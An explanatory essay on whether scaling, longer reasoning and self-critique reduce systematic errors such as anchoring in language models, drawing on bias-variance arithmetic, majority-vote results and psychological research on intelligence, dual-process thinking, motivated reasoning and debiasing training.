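# Do Scaling and Reflection Reduce Systematic Reasoning Errors in AI Models?

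## The question and the terms it depends on

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make two kinds of mistakes. Some vary between attempts, so asking again may produce the right answer. Others go in the same direction every time. Psychologists have studied the second kind in people since the 1970s and call them cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgment or choice from a stated norm, such as logic or the rules of probability.

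Anchoring, one of the best-known systematic errors, occurs when an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards itself. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

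Language models show a similar effect. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" in front of a question about the weight of a pelican. Using anchors of this kind and "higher or lower?" questions like Tversky and Kahneman's, they counted 22% to 61% of questions as anchored, depending on the model. The direction of the shift is also predictable. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four small models questions preceded by a low or a high slot-machine number. For a true answer of 27 days, the numbers were 15 and 49. They compared the results with prompts in which a row of Xs replaced the number. On average, low numbers moved all four models' estimates down and high numbers moved them up.

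The strength of the pull now varies widely between models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) measures it with an index that is 0 when estimates ignore a random number and 1 when they move as far as the number does. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed only a small average pull. This difference is hard to interpret, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the screening questions correctly, which left little room for an irrelevant number to shift its estimates. The models also differ in size, training and how much they reason before answering, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

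Four changes might remove an error like this one. Developers could make the model larger. The model could also reason for longer before it answers, examine and revise its first answer, or modify itself by training on its own outputs or even altering its own weights or code. The question is whether any of these changes removes systematic errors, or whether they mostly remove unsystematic ones.

### What the four changes alter

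A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. A training program uses data to set the function's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how passages in an enormous body of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. Post-training then makes the network useful, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can go to outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or to outputs that pass a check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that works (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

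These stages have different targets, which matters for bias. Predicting text well means predicting what people would write, including their biases. Huang and colleagues cite this inheritance from human writing as a reason for concern. Human preferences track correctness only as far as the people giving feedback can recognise it. Verifiable rewards target correctness directly, but only on questions with checkable answers.

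Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, its training data or its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Scaling is appealing because the average prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve, a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the error by roughly the same factor. The curve describes total error on the training task, so it doesn't show which errors disappear first.

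A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is the text it produces while working towards the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then justifies each line, claiming for instance that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model first goes through the clues, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. According to the same report, by early 2026 capability gains came increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

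Reflection means further thought about a problem or an answer. It includes both longer reasoning and self-critique, in which a model examines its earlier answer and keeps or changes it. Self-critique differs from correction with external feedback, where information about the answer's correctness comes from outside the model, such as from a test result, a proof checker, or a person.

Humans still control the training process when they make a model larger or have it reason for longer. In self-training, by contrast, the model produces outputs, a verifier (the model itself, another model or a program) selects among them, and the model trains on the selection. Self-modification is a broader term for any change that a system makes to its own weights, code or training process.

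### Systematic and random error

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and a model estimates it many times. The estimates average 130, with a standard deviation of 20. The gap of 30 between the average and the truth is the bias, or systematic error. The scatter around the average is the random error, which statisticians measure by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two add up in a simple way:

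mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here that is 30² + 20² = 900 + 400 = 1,300. The equation holds because each estimate's error is its difference from the average estimate plus the average estimate's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimates' deviations from their own average cancel out.

If the model makes four independent estimates and takes their mean, the variance drops from 400 to 100, because averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. The bias stays at 30, because each estimate is still 30 too high on average. The error is now 900 + 100 = 1,000. Averaging a hundred estimates would bring it to 904, but no number of estimates would bring it below 900.

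Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate systematic error with a team at a shooting range whose shots all land off target in the same area. The team's next shot is likely to land there too. Taking more shots makes it clearer where the rifle is pointing but doesn't bring its aim any closer to the bull's-eye.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on a science test. As the arithmetic predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Averaging reduces variance this much only when the errors are independent. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four of them leaves a variance of 250 instead of 100. Jhang points out that five estimates in a single reply are not independent, since the model generates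 each one with the earlier ones in its context. Asking for five estimates in one reply therefore reduces even random error less than averaging five independent estimates would.

Which errors the formula counts as systematic depends on what is repeated. Textbook treatments imagine training the model many times on different data, while Hägele and colleagues sample answers repeatedly from one finished model, which is closer to what a user encounters. The classification also depends on whether answers to different prompts are pooled. On the question whose true answer is 27 days, including 15 in the prompt pulls the answer down every time, and including 49 pulls it up every time. When the answers from both prompts are pooled, these pulls partly cancel in the average and widen the spread instead, so the same anchoring shows up as variance.

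"Bias" also has two meanings, which Daniel Kahneman separates in Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: an average error, and the psychological mechanism that produces errors. The mechanism can operate even when the answer is correct. If a model would have guessed 20 days but seeing the 49 raises its guess to 27, the correct answer, the model has still been anchored. Owusu and colleagues therefore needed the prompts with Xs and could not simply compare the answers with the truth.

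Hägele and colleagues divide the bias term into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. Better training can shrink the first part but has no obvious way of shrinking the second, since a model that fits a flawed objective more closely also reproduces its flaws more closely. Hägele and colleagues expect the second part to dominate when developers specify the objective poorly and models become very capable.

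### The same point for votes

When a question has two possible answers rather than a numerical one, the equivalent of averaging is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each independent attempt is right with probability 0.6. The majority of three attempts is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so voting raises accuracy to 0.648. If each attempt is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.352, so voting lowers accuracy.

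More votes widen the gap between the two cases. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining repeated outputs, gives a bound under which a majority of 301 attempts is right with probability at least 0.997 in the first case and at most 0.003 in the second. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about committees, applied to samples from a model. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, the vote will still converge on the right answer.

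For votes, an error is systematic when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this makes a majority vote worse than a single attempt, using 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained a great deal, so the average alone would have hidden the losses. Both models were weak on this test, and a stronger model would presumably have fewer questions on which a wrong answer leads.

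In the extreme case, running a model repeatedly does not measurably reduce its error. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters and ran each model five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the worst-represented group, the error from taking the majority of five runs was statistically indistinguishable from the error of a single run.

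### Three questions that come apart

"Does the model get better?" can mean at least three things: whether accuracy rises, whether systematic error falls in absolute size, and whether it falls as a share of the remaining error. Variations on the estimate of 100 show how easily one of these can improve while another gets worse.

| Change | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Systematic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
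| Starting point (average 130, standard deviation 20) | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 69% |
| Spread halves, average stays at 130 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Average moves to 120, spread halves | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Average moves to 120, spread stays the same | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| Average stays at 130, standard deviation rises to 30 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |

Halving the spread makes the model more accurate but leaves its bias unchanged. When the average also moves to 120, the bias shrinks by a third, but systematic error makes up a larger share of the remaining error than it did at the start. In the last row, the systematic share falls only because the model has become more erratic, and every estimate is less trustworthy than before.

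Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the random share of the total error, which is 100% minus the last column. They warn that this share can rise while the total error falls, as happens when the average moves to 120 and the spread stays the same. Larger models could therefore be found "more incoherent" even if they are better in every absolute respect. They could also be found "more coherent" without any change in their bias.

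The questions can have different answers in real models as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models of two sizes with reasoning mode on and off, without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over five benchmarks. But two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

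## What is known about intelligence, reflection and bias in people

Psychologists have asked a version of this question about people. They can compare people who score high and low on intelligence tests, since they can't enlarge a person's brain. They can also give people more time, ask them to reconsider, or train them to avoid particular errors.

Most of the errors studied in this research are drawn from the work of Tversky and Kahneman. They argued that people answer hard questions about probability and value with mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well enough but fail in predictable directions. In a problem they published in 1983, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They found that 85% of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Psychologists call this error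 the conjunction effect. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description cannot be more probable than the second.

The framing effect appears when two descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose a response to a disease that would kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. Psychologists still argue about whether some of these answers are errors, a debate that Stanovich and West (2000) reviewed in *Individual differences in reasoning*, but the patterns are well established.

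### How slow thinking should correct a fast error

The most influential explanation of these errors divides thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, and use little working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate, and depend heavily on working memory. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version of this dual-process theory in which Type 1 processing supplies a default answer that stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

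In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05.

Correcting the first answer takes three things. The person has to notice that 10 cents may be wrong, perhaps by adding up the prices. They also have to know a rule that gives the right answer, here simple algebra. Stanovich calls this kind of knowledge "mindware" in his Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought*. Finally, the person has to make the effort to set the first answer aside and work out another. On the standard view, as Thompson and colleagues (2018) describe it, this effort takes both mental capacity and the motivation to use it.

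A hypothetical example shows why it matters which of these a person lacks. Suppose someone notices a possible error 30% of the time, knows the right rule 90% of the time, and completes 90% of the corrections they begin. If these chances are independent, the person corrects 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24% of their errors. Always knowing the rule and completing every correction would raise this only to 30%, but noticing twice as often would raise it to 49%. So if intelligence mainly gives people better rules and more capacity, it won't do much about errors they never notice.

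The steps depend on each other, because someone who doesn't know the rule has little reason to notice a conflict with it. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports that Šrol and De Neys found knowledge of logical principles to be the best predictor of who detects a bias. Pennycook and colleagues (2015) argue that people fail both at detecting the conflict and at setting aside their first answer.

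### Which biases shrink with cognitive ability

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) compared university students of higher and lower cognitive ability in seven studies. In a typical design, each student saw only one version of a problem, for example with either a high or a low anchor. For most of the well-known biases, the difference in answers between versions was no smaller among students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. In a further experiment, higher-ability students tended to avoid four biases.

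| Bias | What people do | Smaller in abler students? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull an estimate | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when the wording changes | No |
| Conjunction effect | Rate two things together as likelier than one of them | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignore how common something is in general | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continue because of money already spent | No |
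| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
| Myside bias | Weigh evidence in favour of their own side | No |
| Belief bias | Call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Predict red 70% of the time when red comes up 70% of the time | Yes |
| Matching bias | Test a rule by checking only the cards it mentions | Yes |

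Probability matching is an example from the last group. If red comes up on 70% of trials, someone who always predicts red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts red on a random 70% of trials will be right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. A student can work this out from the information in the problem.

Stanovich and West explain the split by whether a task makes it clear that people should hold back their first response. In a test of belief bias, the instructions tell students to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health, and then ask whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. Students therefore know to ignore their beliefs, and they differ in how well they can do so. Students in an anchoring test get no such warning, because each sees only one anchor.

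Their experiment on car safety supports the same conclusion. They told one group of American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban its sale. Another group read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban its sale. The difference was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it. No student saw both questions, so none could have noticed the inconsistency.

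The samples limit how much one can conclude from these null results. The students' average SAT score was about 0.6 standard deviations above the national mean, and the spread of their scores was only 55% to 70% as wide, according to a passage from the 2008 paper quoted in the comments on lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011). A narrow range of ability weakens any correlation with ability. If the spread is 60% of the national one, the usual statistical correction raises an observed correlation of 0.10 to about 0.17, and one of 0.30 to about 0.46. But the correction does not change a correlation of zero, and it assumes that the relationship is equally strong outside the sampled range.

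Performance on some other tasks does correlate with intelligence. In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), Stanovich and West give correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squared, these figures mean that intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which measures of rationality rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It leaves open whether rationality and intelligence are distinct at all.

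Research on framing shows how much a study's design can matter. Toplak and colleagues found that intelligence predicted resistance to framing, which seems to contradict the table. But tests of this resistance usually show both wordings to the same person, who can then notice that they are equivalent and make the answers agree. That is easier than being unaffected by a wording when it is the only one you see. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* finds that a habit of careful thinking gives little protection against framing, with an effect between very small and small, and concludes that fast thinking can't be the main cause of framing effects.

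More intelligent people still seem to lack a reliable sense of when to use their ability. In one puzzle from Stanovich's article, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. More than 80% of people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most people can work through the two cases when "cannot be determined" is not an option. High-IQ people are only slightly more likely than others to do so without that hint.

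Doubt also seems to help people avoid bias. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven bias tasks. People with higher reasoning ability did better, but so did people who were generally less confident in their answers and needed more confidence before acting on them.

### The bias blind spot

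If noticing is the weak step, it matters whether people know they are biased. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) gave 482 undergraduates descriptions of classic biases, such as anchoring, and asked how prone they and the average student were to each one. The students mostly rated themselves less prone than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. A second study found the same pattern.

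This gap was no smaller among students with higher ability, and if anything it was slightly larger. West and colleagues also measured the biases directly, and students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding them. This suggests that the abler students were not just right to see themselves as less biased, although ability does protect against some biases.

West and colleagues' finding concerns what people believe about their own bias, but popular accounts turned it into a claim that clever people are more biased. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, corrects one such account by quoting the researchers' statement that most biases are less common among people with greater cognitive ability. The finding suggests that asking people how biased they are is a poor way to measure their bias.

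### What people answer before they have time to think

The override account, in which slow thought corrects fast errors, also implies that people who reach the right answer should usually have had the wrong one first. Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that most earlier evidence could not test this. Correct answers take longer on average, and time pressure makes errors more common, but both would also be true if good reasoners started with slow thought and never considered the wrong answer.

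Participants answered each problem twice, first as fast as possible and then with unlimited time. One kind of problem described a guest as "strong", which fits the stereotype of a boxer, at an event attended by 995 IT technicians and 5 professional boxers. The guest would be more likely to be a boxer only if that description were more than 199 times as common among boxers as among technicians. A control version swapped the numbers, so that the stereotype and the base rate both pointed to "boxer". A second kind of problem asked people to judge whether a conclusion followed logically when its believability suggested otherwise.

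It is hard to make sure that the first answer is intuitive, since people might think before answering despite the instructions. Bago and De Neys therefore ran four experiments. In the first, they only told people to answer quickly. In the second, they set a strict deadline. In the third, they gave people another task that occupied working memory, and in the fourth, they combined this task with the deadline.

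In four experiments with very similar results, Bago and De Neys found that people who ended with the right answer had usually given it the first time as well. Under the override account, most people would instead be wrong both times, or wrong at first and then right. With two possible answers, some first responses would be right by luck, but people gave the correct ones quickly and with high confidence, which guessing doesn't explain. In a later set of seven studies, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had also solved it before they had time to deliberate.

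Slow thinking did lead some people to change a wrong answer to a right one. Many others were wrong both times, which the older account also allows. But the experiments undermine the idea that a correct answer normally comes from correcting a wrong one. Bago and De Neys propose instead that people can have several intuitions at once, some of them logical, and that the relative strength of these intuitions largely decides the answer.

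Other evidence suggests that even people who answer wrongly detect the conflict. They take longer and feel less confident on problems where the stereotype and the base rate disagree than on the control versions. Bago and De Neys acknowledge that some researchers dispute how to interpret these results. But if people who answer wrongly do detect the conflict, detection is a matter of degree, and a weak sense that something is wrong may not be enough to change their answer.

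Ability seems to affect the first answer too. Thompson and colleagues asked people to judge some problems by the statistics and others by the stereotype. Even under a deadline, people of higher cognitive capacity had more trouble ignoring the statistics than ignoring the stereotype, while the reverse was true for people of lower capacity. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive capacity predicted correct first answers better than it predicted later corrections. Able reasoners may do well because years of practice have made the right rule automatic.

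Extra time to think does not always help. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which giving people more time sometimes made them more likely to accept a conclusion because they already believed it.

### When reasoning serves a conclusion

Sometimes a person has an answer they would like to be true. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill with numbers protects people from misreading data in this situation. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from a trial of a skin cream:

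| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 223 of 298 people who used the cream (75%) and in 107 of 128 who didn't (84%), so users did worse, although the obvious reading is that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half the participants in each version, so that the data sometimes showed the cream or the ban working and sometimes didn't.

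On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better whichever result the data showed. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people low in numeracy, those whose politics the correct answer suited were 25 percentage points more likely to get it right than those whose politics it contradicted. Among people high in numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues conclude that skilled people use their skill selectively. They think such people accept the obvious reading of the data when it suits them, but check the ratios and find the error when it doesn't.

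The second part of the finding, that the gap grows with numeracy, has not held up consistently. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) did not find it, and Kahan and Peters responded with new data that they said supported the original result. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used immigration policy instead of guns. Their 746 participants also read the data in line with their outlook, but the most numerate were not more polarised. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. There is decent evidence that numeracy doesn't remove the bias, but much weaker evidence that it makes the bias worse.

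Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) also question whether motives are the cause, because people on different political sides have different prior beliefs as well as different wishes. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans work might sensibly recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a physicist would recheck a surprising measurement. This would produce the same pattern without any desire to protect an identity. Errors in reading the table would still be systematic, because those that suit the reader's beliefs would go unnoticed more often than those that don't.

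### Did reasoning evolve for argument?

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, offer a reason to expect this asymmetry. They propose that the main function of reasoning is social, in that people produce reasons to persuade others and evaluate other people's reasons to avoid being misled. If reasoning had evolved to help individuals find the truth, they argue, it would be odd that people search so readily for support for what they already think. A person trying to persuade gains from finding arguments for their own side, and can leave the objections to the listener. The listener gains from being demanding, but also from accepting good arguments, because someone who rejected every argument would learn nothing from others.

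On this theory, people should be lenient with their own arguments and stricter with other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking people to justify their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate arguments attributed to others, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they had become more discerning as well as harsher.

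Groups should also do better than individuals, provided that their members argue. Moshman and Geil (1998) used a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 15 of 20 small groups (75%). If groups succeeded exactly when at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, we would expect 38% of five-person groups (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% of six-person groups to solve it. Discussion apparently helped some groups reach an answer that none of their members would have reached alone.

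The evolutionary claim is harder to establish than these results. The title of Evans's commentary on Mercier and Sperber, *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*, sums up the common objection that people also reason to plan, to imagine consequences and to solve practical problems, often with nobody to persuade. A capacity that evolved for those purposes could still be lazy and one-sided, because checking one's own work takes effort and an imperfect answer is often good enough. People could likewise be stricter with others' answers because they have less invested in them. The experiments support the claim that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them, but they don't show why. Group discussion works best on problems where a correct argument is easy to recognise once someone has made it, and if all the members share a bias, there may be nobody to object.

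### What training and instructions achieve

Simply telling people to be unbiased does little. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Participants still favoured the study that agreed with them when told to be fair and objective, but not when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This strategy, called "considering the opposite", also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that car experts were less affected by an anchor when they first had to say what might be wrong with it.

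The strategy prompts people to look for objections, which they usually don't think to do by themselves. But it can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. When they asked people for ten ways things could have turned out differently, the bias increased. People found it hard to think of ten, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

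Training can have more lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game or watch a video that taught them about biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times.

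Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. They used the same kind of game with 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Whether students trained before or after the case depended on their timetable. Those who trained before it were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the students didn't know that the case measured their bias.

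The wider literature is less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that measured how often people committed biases, training improved performance by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every study had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, the researchers stress that successful teaching needs a lot of practice and immediate feedback.

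Much less is known about whether the benefits last and carry over to other tasks. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that measured effects after at least two weeks, and only one that adequately tested transfer to a different task or context. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studied a class that taught students to follow five reasoning rules, such as not inferring causes from correlations alone. In the field experiment, the benefits lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. This is good evidence of retention, but only for the rules that the class taught.

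Training may also work by changing the first answer. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) briefly explained the bat-and-ball problem to people who had got it wrong. Many then solved new versions correctly even when they had to answer at once. This fits the two-response experiments, which suggest that able reasoners' first answers are often already correct.

### What this suggests about other reasoners

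These findings yield several hypotheses that one could test on any reasoner, human or not:

- More ability should help most when the task makes it clear that the first answer may be wrong. It should help least when the reasoner sees only one version of a problem and nothing about it looks suspicious.
- A more capable reasoner may have better first answers without being better at correcting bad ones. To tell these apart, one has to record the answer before and after deliberation.
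- Extra thought can go into defending an answer. This is likeliest when the reasoner already favours a conclusion, and it should show up as errors that mostly point the same way.
- A reasoner may judge an argument more accurately when it seems to come from someone else.
- Feedback on a particular bias should reduce that bias. Whether it reduces others needs separate testing, and the reasoner's own account of how biased it is won't settle the matter.

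There are good reasons to test these findings in language models before assuming they carry over. Stanovich and West compared different students within a fairly narrow range of ability. Scaling changes the system itself, sometimes increasing training compute by a factor of a thousand or more, and a correlation of zero among students is weak evidence about the effect of such a large change. A bias could be the same size in every student and still disappear in a system that learns differently.

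The division between fast and slow thinking also fits models only loosely. A model's immediate answer can draw on an enormous amount of training, and its chain of thought is more text from the same network, not the product of a separate slow process. People avoid effort because thinking is tiring and takes time from other things. A model does not get tired, and its developers largely decide how long it reasons, so a failure to think hard enough may be easier to fix in a model than in a person. A failure to notice errors may be no easier to fix, as models have often had trouble correcting their own mistakes without outside help.

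Motives are the most doubtful part of the comparison. Kahan and colleagues' explanation depends on people having a political identity to protect, and Mercier and Sperber's depends on a long history of people persuading each other. A model has neither in any obvious sense. It could still develop similar habits, because it learns from text by people who were often arguing for something, and because training on human preferences can reward an answer for being convincing.

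## What counts as a bias and how benchmarks measure it in models

Applying these ideas to models requires a norm, a standard for deciding which answers are errors. Nobody disputes the norms of arithmetic, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether the popular answers to many classic bias problems are wrong. If a test uses a mistaken norm, a model whose answers move away from that norm may be improving.

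### Four explanations for a gap between answer and norm

Stanovich and West (2000) examined four explanations for why people's answers depart from the norms, each of which would mean that people are still more or less rational.

Random lapses of attention can explain only a small part of the gap between people's answers and the correct ones. If lapses explained all of it, people who erred on one task would be no more likely than others to err on the next, but Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on several reasoning tasks. With a model, one can check for random errors directly by asking the same question many times.

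The norm might also demand more memory or calculation than people have. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought it perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that needs "a brain the size of a blimp". Ability mattered in Stanovich and West's data. Students' SAT scores correlated at 0.55 with their combined performance on seven tasks, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. But on every task, some students with modest SAT scores gave the standard answer, so it can't have been far beyond the students' abilities.

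A third possibility is that people understand the task differently from the experimenter. In the Linda problem, people rank both "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". A reader could reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case ranking it lower is not a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so misreading seems to explain some of the errors but not most of them. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" might similarly mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. The two descriptions would then not be equivalent, and someone could make a different choice under each without contradiction.

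Finally, the experimenter might be applying the wrong norm. In one much-disputed problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness, who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, says the cab was Blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was Blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41%, but many people answer close to 80%. Critics reply that the mix of cabs in the whole city may be a poor guide to which cab was on that street that night.

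### Whether abler reasoners reveal the right norm

Stanovich and West proposed a way to settle such disputes, based on Slovic and Tversky's (1974) idea that people are more likely to accept a sound principle the better they understand it. If so, more able people should follow the correct norm more often than others do, and finding this pattern for a particular norm supports it.

The Linda problem passed this test. Of 150 students, the 121 who ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller had SAT scores 82 points lower, on average, than the 29 who didn't. These students saw both descriptions in one list, unlike those in the later experiments, where ability made no difference. In the disease problem, students who gave consistent answers to the two wordings also had higher SAT scores. Stanovich and West took this as evidence for the standard norms and against the more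 charitable readings.

On the cab problem, by contrast, students who relied mainly on the witness had higher ability scores than those whose answers were near 41%. The same pattern appeared on a medical problem in which 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. A randomly selected person who tests positive has just under a 2% chance of having the disease, but students with higher ability scores were more likely to give an answer above 90%. Stanovich and West suggest that Bayes' rule might not be the right norm for these problems, or not the only reasonable one.

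That is at least arguable for the cab problem. It is much harder to believe for the medical test problem, which states that the person was chosen at random, so the base rate clearly applies. The more able students probably got it wrong. Their agreement with a norm is some evidence for the norm, but it can't outweigh a derivation from assumptions that everyone accepts.

A larger model's answer may be weaker evidence for a disputed norm than a student's. Larger models tend to do better on questions with undisputed answers, which is a reason to give their answers more weight on disputed ones. But a student who avoids the conjunction effect has probably worked something out, while a model may have trained on Tversky and Kahneman's paper and hundreds of explanations of it. Students also learn from textbooks, but they have read far fewer of them. If the model is repeating the experts' answer, its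 agreement adds nothing to what the experts already said. Agreement between several models adds little more, because they learn from much of the same text.

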